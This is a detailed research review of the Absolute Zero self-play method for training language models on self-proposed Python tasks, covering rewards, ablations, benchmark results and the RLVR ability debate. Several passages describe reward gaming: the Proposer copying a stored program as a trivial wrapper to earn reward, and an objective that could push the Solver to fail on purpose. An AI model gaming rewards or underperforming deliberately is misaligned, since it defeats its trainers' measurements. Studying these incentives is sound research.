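The alternative is to reward measured progress. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines learning progress as the change in a student's performance from one point in training to the next:

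$$LP(\theta',\theta) = m(\theta') - m(\theta).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the student's parameters before and after a step. The teacher receives this extra reward on top of a basic reward for getting the student to a target performance. Over a whole run, the changes in performance add up to the final performance minus the initial performance, so the teacher can't earn more reward by making the student forget things and relearn them. In experiments, teachers with the extra reward learned to teach more effectively than teachers with the basic reward alone.

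*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A teacher writes practice problems for a student and earns a reward when the student improves on a set of hard mathematics problems that it had initially failed in all 128 attempts. AZR's reward would be zero on each of those hard problems, but this teacher can earn credit for any practice problem that helps the student solve them, whatever the practice problem's own solve rate.

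Rewarding measured progress would rule out the guessing game with four answers, because practising it improves nothing else. But progress has to be measured on something. Sundaram and colleagues use existing benchmark problems, so their teacher depends on the kind of outside data that AZR is supposed to do without. Measuring progress also takes more compute, because the student has to train on the proposed problems and then be tested before the teacher gets its reward, whereas AZR needs only eight attempts at a problem to calculate the reward.

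### The reward acts only through the Proposer

AZR gives the Solver every valid new task, including tasks it has just solved in all eight attempts or in none. Some of the Solver's practice is therefore wasted until the reward has trained the Proposer to write better tasks.

Rutherford and colleagues instead use their score to pick training levels directly. R-Zero combines both methods. It rewards the problem-writing model for producing problems of suitable difficulty, then has it write 8,000 candidates and keeps only those where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues found that removing this filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7.

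That is a substantial drop, but it may be weak evidence about AZR, because the filter also removes many problems whose majority answer is wrong. AZR could add a difficulty filter with almost no extra computation, since it already has the eight attempts. The filter would wrongly discard some difficult but solvable tasks, including about 43% of those with a true solve rate of 10%, because all eight attempts would fail.

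### How much does it help to train the Proposer?

The researchers tested two parts of the Proposer's role by removing each from the 7-billion-parameter base model's run:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer role not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past examples in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |

Leaving the Proposer untrained lowers AZR's score by 2.4 points in mathematics and 0.4 in coding, or 1.4 overall. The run without past examples, described earlier, lost more: 5.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 in coding. The base model scores 39.8 overall, so AZR keeps 5.6 of its 7.0-point gain even when the learnability reward never updates the weights. The researchers conclude that training the Proposer may not be the most important part of the system for now.

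A result of 1.4 points is surprisingly modest for the reward that gives the method much of its appeal. It is also hard to interpret because it combines several effects.

The 1.4 points gained by training the Proposer may overstate the importance of the learnability reward. Training also teaches the Proposer to write valid tasks, because invalid proposals score −1. An untrained Proposer presumably writes fewer valid tasks, so the Solver gets more old ones as filler, which may account for some of the gain. A Proposer that earned the same reward for every valid task would show how much rewarding suitable difficulty adds, but the researchers don't report such a run.

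Because both roles share the same weights, learning to propose tasks can interfere with learning to solve them. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason for the small difference. If they are right, the 1.4 points are the gain from better tasks minus the loss from interference.

The "untrained" Proposer also changes as the Solver learns, because it is the current model prompted to propose tasks. A model that gets better at tracing programs may well get better at writing them. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if the tasks stopped changing with the model.

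R-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because it uses two separate models, one to write problems and one to solve them. Huang and colleagues compared Solvers trained on problems from an untrained problem writer with Solvers from the full system. Training the problem writer added 4.9 points to the mathematics average for one model and between 1.5 and 1.8 points for the three others. AZR's 2.4-point difference in mathematics is in the same range. The software system of Wei and colleagues also did better when it kept creating new bugs than when it trained only on bugs from earlier rounds. These results suggest that training the Proposer gives a moderate benefit, and that the model can learn a great deal from tasks it wasn't trained to write.

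### Past examples as a source of variety

The past examples matter more, perhaps because they make the tasks more varied. A model that answers the same prompt repeatedly tends to produce similar programs, so AZR's changing examples give it a new starting point on every attempt. The untrained Proposer still gets these changing examples.

Unlike AZR, R-Zero always gives its problem writer the same prompt, so it relies on a repetition penalty for variety. The software groups the problems in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and a problem in a group that fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25 from its reward. Without the penalty, R-Zero's mathematics average dropped by 3.3 points and its general average by 2.4. AZR seems to get much of the same benefit from its varied prompts.

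When the researchers filled the initial buffer with LeetCode problems instead of the base model's own programs, coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower. They suggest that the model's own programs may be better starting material for mathematical reasoning, but did not test this directly.

The researchers also tried sampling recent examples more often, and saw signs of collapse. *Absolute Zero* gives no details, but this could happen if the model wrote many similar programs in one round, which would then fill the next round's prompts and lead to more of the same. Uniform sampling weakens this loop because the new programs are only a small part of a large buffer. The researchers chose it for its simplicity, but it may also help prevent collapse.

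### What the researchers tried and dropped

The most ambitious idea was to have the Proposer build composite programs out of old ones. For a random half of the deduction and abduction proposals, the training program picked one to three stored programs and prompted the Proposer to use all of them in a new one. Since the stored programs should get harder during training, the combinations should too.

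The model often took one stored program $g$ and returned $g(x)$. This satisfies the instruction to use $g$ but adds nothing to $g$. The learnability reward doesn't prevent this shortcut, because the copy earns whatever $g$ would earn on that input. If $g$ is still moderately difficult, copying it is an easy way to get a good reward.

The researchers suggest running both programs and penalising the Proposer if the results are the same, but leave this for later work. A model could get around this check by returning $g(x)+1$. The composite programs made no significant difference to performance, so the final system doesn't use them.

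Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their model only a basic instruction to introduce bugs. It settled on superficial one-line changes that taught the Solver little. Telling the model to remove larger pieces of code, or to undo past changes to the software, worked better. They also built on old material by turning the Solver's failed repairs into new bugs. A failed repair contains a mistake the model really makes, so it can't be an empty wrapper around an old task.

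The AZR team also tried giving the Proposer extra reward for complex or diverse tasks. They measured complexity with Halstead's measure and a standard index of how easy code is to maintain. For diversity, they used the edit distance from the examples in the prompt and a "surprise" reward for inputs or outputs that had rarely come up before. None of these rewards made a significant difference to performance.

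There are at least two plausible reasons. Complexity and diversity rose during training even without a reward for them, so there may have been little left to gain. The measures are also flawed, so a model can raise them without writing a more useful task.

The researchers tested four ways of combining the extra rewards with the main learnability reward. Adding them all together gave the most stable runs, possibly because the totals varied less. But addition weakens the purpose of the learnability reward, because the Proposer can earn something for an impossible task by making it complicated or unusual. If the extra rewards were multiplied by the learnability reward instead, a task that the Solver never solves would still earn nothing.

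### Partners up to a point

The researchers noticed that during training, when either the Proposer's or the Solver's reward went up, the other's often went down. They call the relationship "mildly adversarial" but cooperative overall, because the Proposer earns no reward for tasks that the Solver can't solve.

The Solver always does better when $p$ is higher. By the formula for the average reward, the Proposer also does better as $p$ rises from 0 to 26%, so both roles benefit when a very hard task gets easier. Above 26%, their interests conflict because the Proposer benefits from making the task harder. In the Alice and Bob games described earlier, this conflict can continue down to zero. More attempts per task would bring AZR closer to that situation, since with 64 attempts the roles would agree only below 6%.

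Because one model plays both roles, the general objective, taken literally, would sometimes encourage the Solver to help the Proposer by failing on purpose. The Proposer's reward depends on the Solver's success rate, so if $\lambda$ is below 1, making the Solver worse on easy tasks can increase the total. AZR's update rule removes this incentive by treating the Proposer's reward as a fixed score and using it to adjust only the proposal. Each Solver response is adjusted according to its own score, and wrong answers always score less than correct ones in the right format. The Solver also cannot fail only in the eight attempts that measure difficulty, because it sees the same question when its answer counts towards training.

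Sharing weights can still cause unintended problems. Huang and colleagues built a version of R-Zero with one model in both roles. After the first iteration, it scored 47.3 in mathematics, compared with 48.1 for the two-model version, and its majority answers were correct 63% of the time, compared with 71%. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Overconfidence would not affect AZR's answer key, because the executor computes it, but the drop in performance is consistent with some interference between the roles.

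Chae and colleagues found another problem in AZR. The entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, fell during training, so the model explored fewer alternatives. In the 3-billion-parameter Coder model, entropy fell less when they stopped training the Proposer role. Their explanation is that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the same weights. The Proposer's entropy stayed above the Solver's throughout, and they suggest that encouraging more varied proposals might slow the decline.

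## How much did the model improve?

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on nine benchmarks written by people. Three test coding. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require short Python functions, and LiveCodeBench requires solutions to programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and February 2025. The other six test mathematics: the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the 2023 AMC (an easier American school competition), MATH-500, Minerva (university-level science questions) and OlympiadBench. None of the nine uses AZR's triplets, although an induction task with a detailed message is similar to a HumanEval+ problem.

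Each model answered each problem once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. As in the earlier tables, the overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. Each coding benchmark therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score and each mathematics benchmark for a twelfth, regardless of how many problems it contains.

### AZR against models trained on human-made problems

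The main comparison covers ten rival models, each with 7 billion parameters. Their developers trained six on code (four versions of AceCoder and two of CodeR1) and three on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They trained the tenth, PRIME-Zero, on 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems. One of the CodeR1 models had the smallest training set, with 2,000 problems.

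The table gives the scores that *Absolute Zero* reports for the two AZR models, their main rivals, and the models most of these systems started from. "Instruct" is Alibaba's own assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Started from | Human-made problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
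| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| **AZR** | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| **AZR** | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 (2k) | Instruct | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| AceCoder (best) | Instruct | 22,000 | 58.3 | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| CodeR1 (12k) | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
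| Oat-Zero | Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| AceCoder (best) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | unclear | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

AZR raised the Coder model's average score, which weights coding and mathematics equally, from 40.2 to 50.4. This put it 1.8 points ahead of the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, because it did well in both subjects. In coding it beat CodeR1 by only 0.3 points. In mathematics it scored below Open-Reasoner-Zero, Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero, but weak coding results greatly lowered the averages of the last two.

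The top two models were trained from different starting models, so the 1.8 points between them don't compare the training methods directly. When AZR started from the plain base model, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, it scored 46.8, which was 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 human-written mathematics questions. It did about as well as SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from the same model, trained on 8,500 such questions and scored 46.3. AZR also matched Instruct, for which Alibaba used about a million examples to imitate and 150,000 for reinforcement learning. This is an impressive result, since AZR received only one trivial program from outside.

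AZR compares best with other models that started from Coder. The better of the two AceCoder models in that group reached 44.3, about six points below AZR. Most of the gap is in mathematics, which neither AceCoder's training nor AZR's covered. The comparison doesn't include a version of Open-Reasoner-Zero that starts from Coder, so it is unclear whether AZR would still lead if it did.

PRIME-Zero's starting point is marked as unclear because the paper lists the Coder model in its results table but Qwen2.5-Math-7B in its table of training data.

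### What "state of the art" meant

*Absolute Zero* claims in its NeurIPS abstract to achieve state-of-the-art overall performance compared with existing zero-setting models. In practice, this meant models of about 7 billion parameters as of May 2025. Four of the ten rivals don't strictly fit the zero-setting label, because they started from Instruct models, which had already learned by imitation.

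Stronger models of the same size already existed outside the zero setting. DeepSeek-AI had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1's written solutions. When Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested it on the same six mathematics benchmarks in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, its scores averaged about 64, compared with 39.1 for the best 7-billion-parameter AZR model. The test settings differed, but hardly by enough to explain the 25-point gap. In May 2025, copying a large model was therefore a much better way to get a small model that was good at mathematics, but AZR's result matters as evidence of what a model can learn without that help.

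### From code to mathematics

AZR trains only on Python tasks, yet most of its gain is in mathematics. Its average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points when training started from the plain base model and by 15.2 when it started from Coder. Six other models trained on code gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, and the researchers conclude that AZR's training transfers across subjects much better than theirs.

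The contrast is real but exaggerated, because four of those six rivals started from Instruct, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. They had much less room for an easy gain, and as a group they lost about a point. (The two CodeR1 models started from a long-context variant of Instruct whose own scores are not in the table, so their change is only approximate.) The two AceCoder models that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The fairest comparison is between those gains and the 15.2 points AZR gained from the same model, which is still a large difference.

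AZR's Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and finished at 39.1, two points above where Instruct began. Much of that gain therefore brought a model that had been poor at mathematics up to the level of an ordinary assistant of the same size.

The researchers make the same argument in the other direction, from mathematics to coding. AZR's coding average rose by 3.2 points when it started from the plain base model and by 5.0 when it started from Coder, while models trained on mathematics gained an average of 2.0 points in coding. The 2.0 average matches the printed scores only if PRIME-Zero is left out. Leaving it out is defensible because it trained on both subjects, but it scored lower in coding than either model it might have started from.

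### Larger models and a different family

The researchers ran the method on four more models. The overall scores below for the plain 14-billion-parameter model are calculated from its results on each benchmark.

| Starting model | Before | After | Coding gain | Mathematics gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 | +10.2 |
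| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | +3.2 | +10.9 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | +2.8 | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

Among the Coder models, the overall gain grows with size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.2 and 13.2 for the two larger ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the method will benefit from further scaling. On tests that closely resemble the training tasks, such as predicting a program's input or output, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 rounds, while the two larger ones kept improving.

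The trend toward larger gains in larger models comes entirely from mathematics, since the coding gain is largest for the middle model. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Coder model also scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one (20.2 against 23.9) and solved no AIME problems, so it had more room to improve. The final scores rise by almost ten points from 3 to 7 billion parameters, but by only three from 7 to 14 billion. For the plain base models, which the paper leaves out of its discussion of scaling, doubling the size raised the gain only from 7.0 to 8.0 points. Three Coder models and two base models are too few to predict what would happen at 70 or 700 billion parameters.

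Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points with AZR and 4.5 with SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on human-written mathematics questions. The researchers suggest that AZR's gains depend on how capable the model is to begin with, which fits Llama's low starting score of 16.0. SimpleRL-Zoo's mathematics training also improved Llama's coding more than AZR's practice on code did, by 5.2 points compared with 3.1. AZR's advantage in transfer may therefore be specific to the Qwen models.

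*Absolute Zero* gives inconsistent figures for the gains of the two larger Coder models. The text gives 10.2 and 13.2 points, but the table beside it gives 10.5 and 13.5. The text is right, because 50.4 minus 40.2 is 10.2 and 53.3 minus 40.1 is 13.2, and the project page uses these figures. The main results table lists a gain of 22.6 points on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, but the score rose from 54.0 to 72.6, a gain of 18.6. The project page repeats this error. Neither error affects the final scores.

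### Where scores fell

Training made some results worse. The biggest loss was on HumanEval+, where the plain 14-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0 to 70.7. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the model solved 12 fewer after training. The plain 7-billion-parameter model also fell, from 73.2 to 71.3. On MBPP+, Llama dropped from 53.7 to 50.8, and the 14-billion-parameter Coder model lost half a point.

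The coding averages hide these losses because all six models improved on LiveCodeBench, by between 4.4 and 13.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained a total of 15.1 points across the three coding benchmarks, with 11.8 from LiveCodeBench and only 0.3 from MBPP+. AZR seems to help most with contest problems that take several steps of reasoning, and little with short, routine functions, which these models could mostly write already. This would make sense for a method that rewards working through programs, but a 12-problem loss on simple functions is hard to dismiss as chance, and it is a real drawback for a method that trains entirely on code.

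### How reliable are the scores?

*Absolute Zero* gives one score per model on each benchmark, with no repeat training runs, random seeds or error bars. Greedy decoding makes the test easier to reproduce because it removes the randomness in how a model picks its words, but a second training run might still produce a better or worse model, and a different set of problems might suit one model more than another.

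On the smallest benchmarks, a few problems can change the score substantially. One problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-question AIME exam and 2.5 points on the 40-question AMC. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model rose from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 and from 3.3 to 10.0 on AIME 2025, but this amounts to only four more problems on the first exam and two on the second.

By a rough calculation, the overall score of AZR's 7-billion-parameter Coder model has a standard error of about 1.3 points, assuming each benchmark's problems are a random sample of those it could have contained. This is the typical amount by which the score would change with a fresh set of problems. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, and probably less, because both models are tested on the same problems and tend to fail the same ones.

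The 10.2-point gain over the starting model is more than five times this large, so luck in the choice of problems can't plausibly explain it, though it could easily explain the 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero. The 0.3-point lead in coding would have been reversed if CodeR1 had solved two more HumanEval+ problems. A more careful claim would have been that AZR roughly tied with the best 7-billion-parameter zero-setting models. This would still have been remarkable, given that AZR used none of their data.

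The lack of repeat runs is a more serious gap, because nobody can estimate from a single run how much results vary between runs. Each repeat of the 7-billion-parameter run would have taken about 240 chip-hours, so many laboratories could have afforded a few. The use of six different starting models partly makes up for this, because all six improved in both coding and mathematics, which would be very unlikely if training had no effect.

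Such scores can be unstable. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

They also retested several of AZR's rivals on the same six mathematics benchmarks, averaging ten runs for AIME and AMC and three for the rest. The table compares these averages with the ones the AZR team reported.

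| Model | Mathematics, AZR team | Mathematics, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Oat-Zero | 44.3 | 43.4 |

The averages agree to within two points, so the AZR team seems to have tested its rivals fairly. Scores on individual exams differ much more. Oat-Zero scored 16.7 on AIME 2025 in the AZR paper but averaged 8.8 in the repeated runs, and 11.0 over another ten runs in *ScaleDiff* (2025). Open-Reasoner-Zero had an unluckily low score of 13.3 on AIME 2024 in the AZR paper, against averages of 19.7 and 17.0 in the other two papers. Replacing its mathematics score with the repeated-run average raises its overall score to 49.3 and cuts AZR's lead to 1.1 points. This is only a rough check because it mixes two test set-ups, but it suggests that the order at the top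 is uncertain.

### How AZR did when other teams ran it

Chae and colleagues used the AZR team's code with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models and confirmed that the trained models do better when given only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the starting models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wingard's small reproduction used a single family of problems, so it isn't evidence for or against the benchmark scores.

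Other teams have since used AZR as a baseline for newer methods, and it has done less well. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, present a system that writes its own problems and can run Python code while solving them. They compared it with AZR and R-Zero on two models from Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
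|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Untrained, able to run Python | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| AZR, able to run Python | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0, able to run Python | 52.5 | 58.2 |

The AZR models scored 3.8 and 3.4 points higher than the untrained models, about a third of AZR's gain in mathematics when it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. But the AZR models could run Python, which accounts for much of the difference. In a fairer comparison, where the untrained models could run it too, AZR raised the smaller model's score by 2.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.6. R-Zero beat AZR on both models without running any code.

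This is the most discouraging independent evidence about AZR, though it has limits. All seven benchmarks are in mathematics, which R-Zero practises directly and AZR doesn't. The comparison doesn't cover coding, where the original AZR did best against its rivals. The team also had more reason to optimise its own method than a baseline. AZR did better on a broader measure that combined the mathematics average with three tests of general reasoning. On that measure, it raised the smaller model's score to 33.6, from 30.3 for the untrained model with Python.

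Python access may also have changed the method itself. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) let AZR use the interpreter during training as well as testing, and *R-Diverse* (2026) also treats AZR as a "tool-augmented" baseline. In the original, the Python environment checks answers, but the Solver can't use it. A Solver that can run code could solve every deduction task by running the given program, and the Proposer would then get no reward for these tasks, however intricate the program. Unless the interpreter was blocked for deduction tasks, AZR with this tool would lose much of the reasoning practice that the original depends on, so its low scores would be weak evidence against the original.

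A third comparison looks more favourable but adds little new evidence on mathematics. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) reports that AZR raised Qwen3-4B's average score on AMC, OlympiadBench and SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, by 3.6 points. Its AMC and OlympiadBench scores for AZR, 50.0 and 41.5, are identical to those in the Agent0 paper, so they may not come from a separate run. The two papers give different scores for the untrained model, so the same 41.5 on OlympiadBench is a gain of 6.7 points in one and 0.5 in the other. The apparent benefit of training can therefore depend heavily on how well the untrained model was tested.

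The SpyRL paper also tested writing, which AZR does not train on. Judges preferred summaries from the AZR-trained models to those from the untrained models 61.5% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 59.0% for Qwen3-8B, where about 50% would be an even match. In creative writing, the rate was between 54% and 58%. R-Zero's summaries were no better than the untrained model's, and its creative writing with Qwen3-4B was slightly worse. SpyRL, which trains on open-ended tasks such as these, won about three quarters of the comparisons in both summarization and creative writing.

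## How much of the gain comes from the base model and from human design?

In AZR, "zero data" means that people give the model no questions, answers or worked solutions after pretraining, except for one trivial program, but they supplied nearly everything else.

The text that the base model learned from contributes the most to the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say Alibaba's Qwen models were pretrained on up to 36 trillion tokens. They suspect that this text includes public code repositories where people had posted benchmark problems with their solutions.

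The AZR researchers designed the task types, prompts, validity rules and rewards. They never trained the model on human-written problems, but they used benchmarks of such problems to choose between versions of the method, for example when they dropped the error-prediction task.

In the ablations, adding induction, a task type that people designed, accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.0-point overall gain, while training the Proposer to set tasks accounts for 1.4. Each ablation was run only once, so this comparison between human design and what the model learned is rough.

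*Absolute Zero* reports, without giving figures, that coding scores in the LeetCode experiment described earlier levelled off at about the same point whether people or the model had written the first tasks. This fits the idea that the base model sets the limit, but it is a weak test because the model keeps adding its own programs to the buffer. If the buffer started with the usual 256 entries, all from LeetCode, they would make up only about 4% of it after 100 rounds.

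### Does training add ability or draw it out?

A base model that answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts can, in some sense, already answer it. Training could raise its success rate to one in two without teaching it anything new. Many researchers suspect that RLVR works mostly in this way, which would help explain how Python exercises could improve a model's results in mathematics competitions.

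One way to test this is to give both models many attempts. The measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem with success probability $p$, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. In practice, researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

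$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on a range of models trained with RLVR. They posted the work in April 2025, a month before the AZR paper, and the two papers have four authors in common, including Andrew Zhao, the first author of *Absolute Zero*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

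| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the number of problems it could solve at all fell by about 43. The pattern was similar for other models and subjects. On the 2024 AIME exam, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given enough attempts. The version trained by SimpleRL-Zoo solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

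With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. The coding results followed the same pattern, and they are harder to dismiss as luck because a program has to pass every test.

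Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as practised at the time only makes better use of those the base model already has.

Their figures are less discouraging for AZR than this conclusion. A model they trained with REINFORCE++, the method that AZR adapts, solved no fewer problems than the base model within 256 attempts (69.7% against 69.1%, a negligible difference). They also left open whether much longer training could beat the base model.

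### Evidence that training can add ability

A model can learn to solve new problems while its overall pass@k falls, for example if training makes 20 problems solvable and 30 others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found this pattern. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable after training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

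Some of these changes must be due to luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will still fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time. A second experiment avoids this objection. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

The most striking result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). The researchers chose a family of tasks, Manufactoria-HAS, on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100. The base model may have had a tiny chance of success, but 12,800 straight failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, so the improvement is learning by any ordinary standard.

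*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that such jumps occur when training makes a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, so that it can complete long solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. AZR could work this way too, since tracing a program is a long chain of small steps.

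Later evidence on the other side is also strong. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions to mathematics problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The mixture also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did. The base model could evidently write most of a correct solution itself once the trained model had chosen a few key tokens. Those choices might still reflect real learning, so the result narrows down where the improvement lies but doesn't settle what it is.

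*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and proves that, with one exception, every update that raises single-attempt success makes some problem harder for the model. But the proof treats training as reweighting a fixed set of solution strategies, which comes close to assuming that training can't create new ones. The Manufactoria result is a good reason to doubt that this assumption always holds.

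A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but suggests that the answer depends on the task. Training mostly makes success more reliable on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but it may produce new abilities near the edge of the model's competence. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence, and it is mildly encouraging for AZR because the Proposer earns the most for tasks that the Solver usually fails.

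### Gains from random rewards

In June 2025, a month after the AZR preprint, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on many experiments with Qwen models. It describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
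|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | +13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code, and it was more accurate when it did. Most of the useless rewards quickly raised the share to around 90%, and the coin toss eventually raised it to over 95%.

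Random rewards can have this effect because of clipping. Under random rewards, clipping pulls a token's probability back once it has risen or fallen by more than 20% of its starting value. But a token that starts at 85% can't rise that far, because it would reach 102%, so clipping only ever corrects it upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

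This mechanism probably doesn't operate in AZR, because AZR's code appears to take a single update step per batch, which removes clipping. AZR's rewards also aren't random. The result for boxed answers is more relevant, because AZR also rewards format.

The plain Qwen2.5-7B, one of AZR's starting models, had the opposite habit. It wrote code in 92% of its MATH-500 answers and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of the answers it wrote in ordinary language. Every reward except the random one clearly improved it, including the reward for wrong answers. Where training changed this habit, 94% of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language. AZR might cause the same switch, since deduction and abduction tasks make the model reason in writing and give a short answer. Counting how many of its mathematics answers contain code before and after training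 would be an easy way to check, but *Absolute Zero* doesn't report such a count.

The AZR team's test seems to have avoided much of this problem, however. The plain model scored 64.8 on MATH-500 in that test, compared with 41.6 in Shao and colleagues' test and 34.5 in Yue and colleagues'. The prompt and the way of choosing tokens can therefore change a score as much as a whole training run can. Because the AZR team started from the highest of the three scores, its reported gain probably owes less to these choices than many other reported gains do.

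Researchers still disagree about why useless rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations: clipping, leaked benchmark questions, and the model's general strength. It concludes that the studies differ too much in their prompts, models and settings to show which explanation is right.

### Leaked benchmark questions

Wu and colleagues argue that benchmark questions leaked into the training data. They showed models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the model reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of MATH-500, and it answered 53.6% of the questions correctly without having seen them in full. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it completed none of the questions.

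They ran the same test on two of AZR's starting models. The table sets their results beside the points that AZR's 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained on each benchmark. (Their AMC set has 83 problems, while AZR's has 40.)

| Benchmark | Completed by Qwen2.5-7B | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B | AZR gain, Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7% | 0% | +17.5 |
| MATH-500 | 21.2% | 3.8% | +18.6 |
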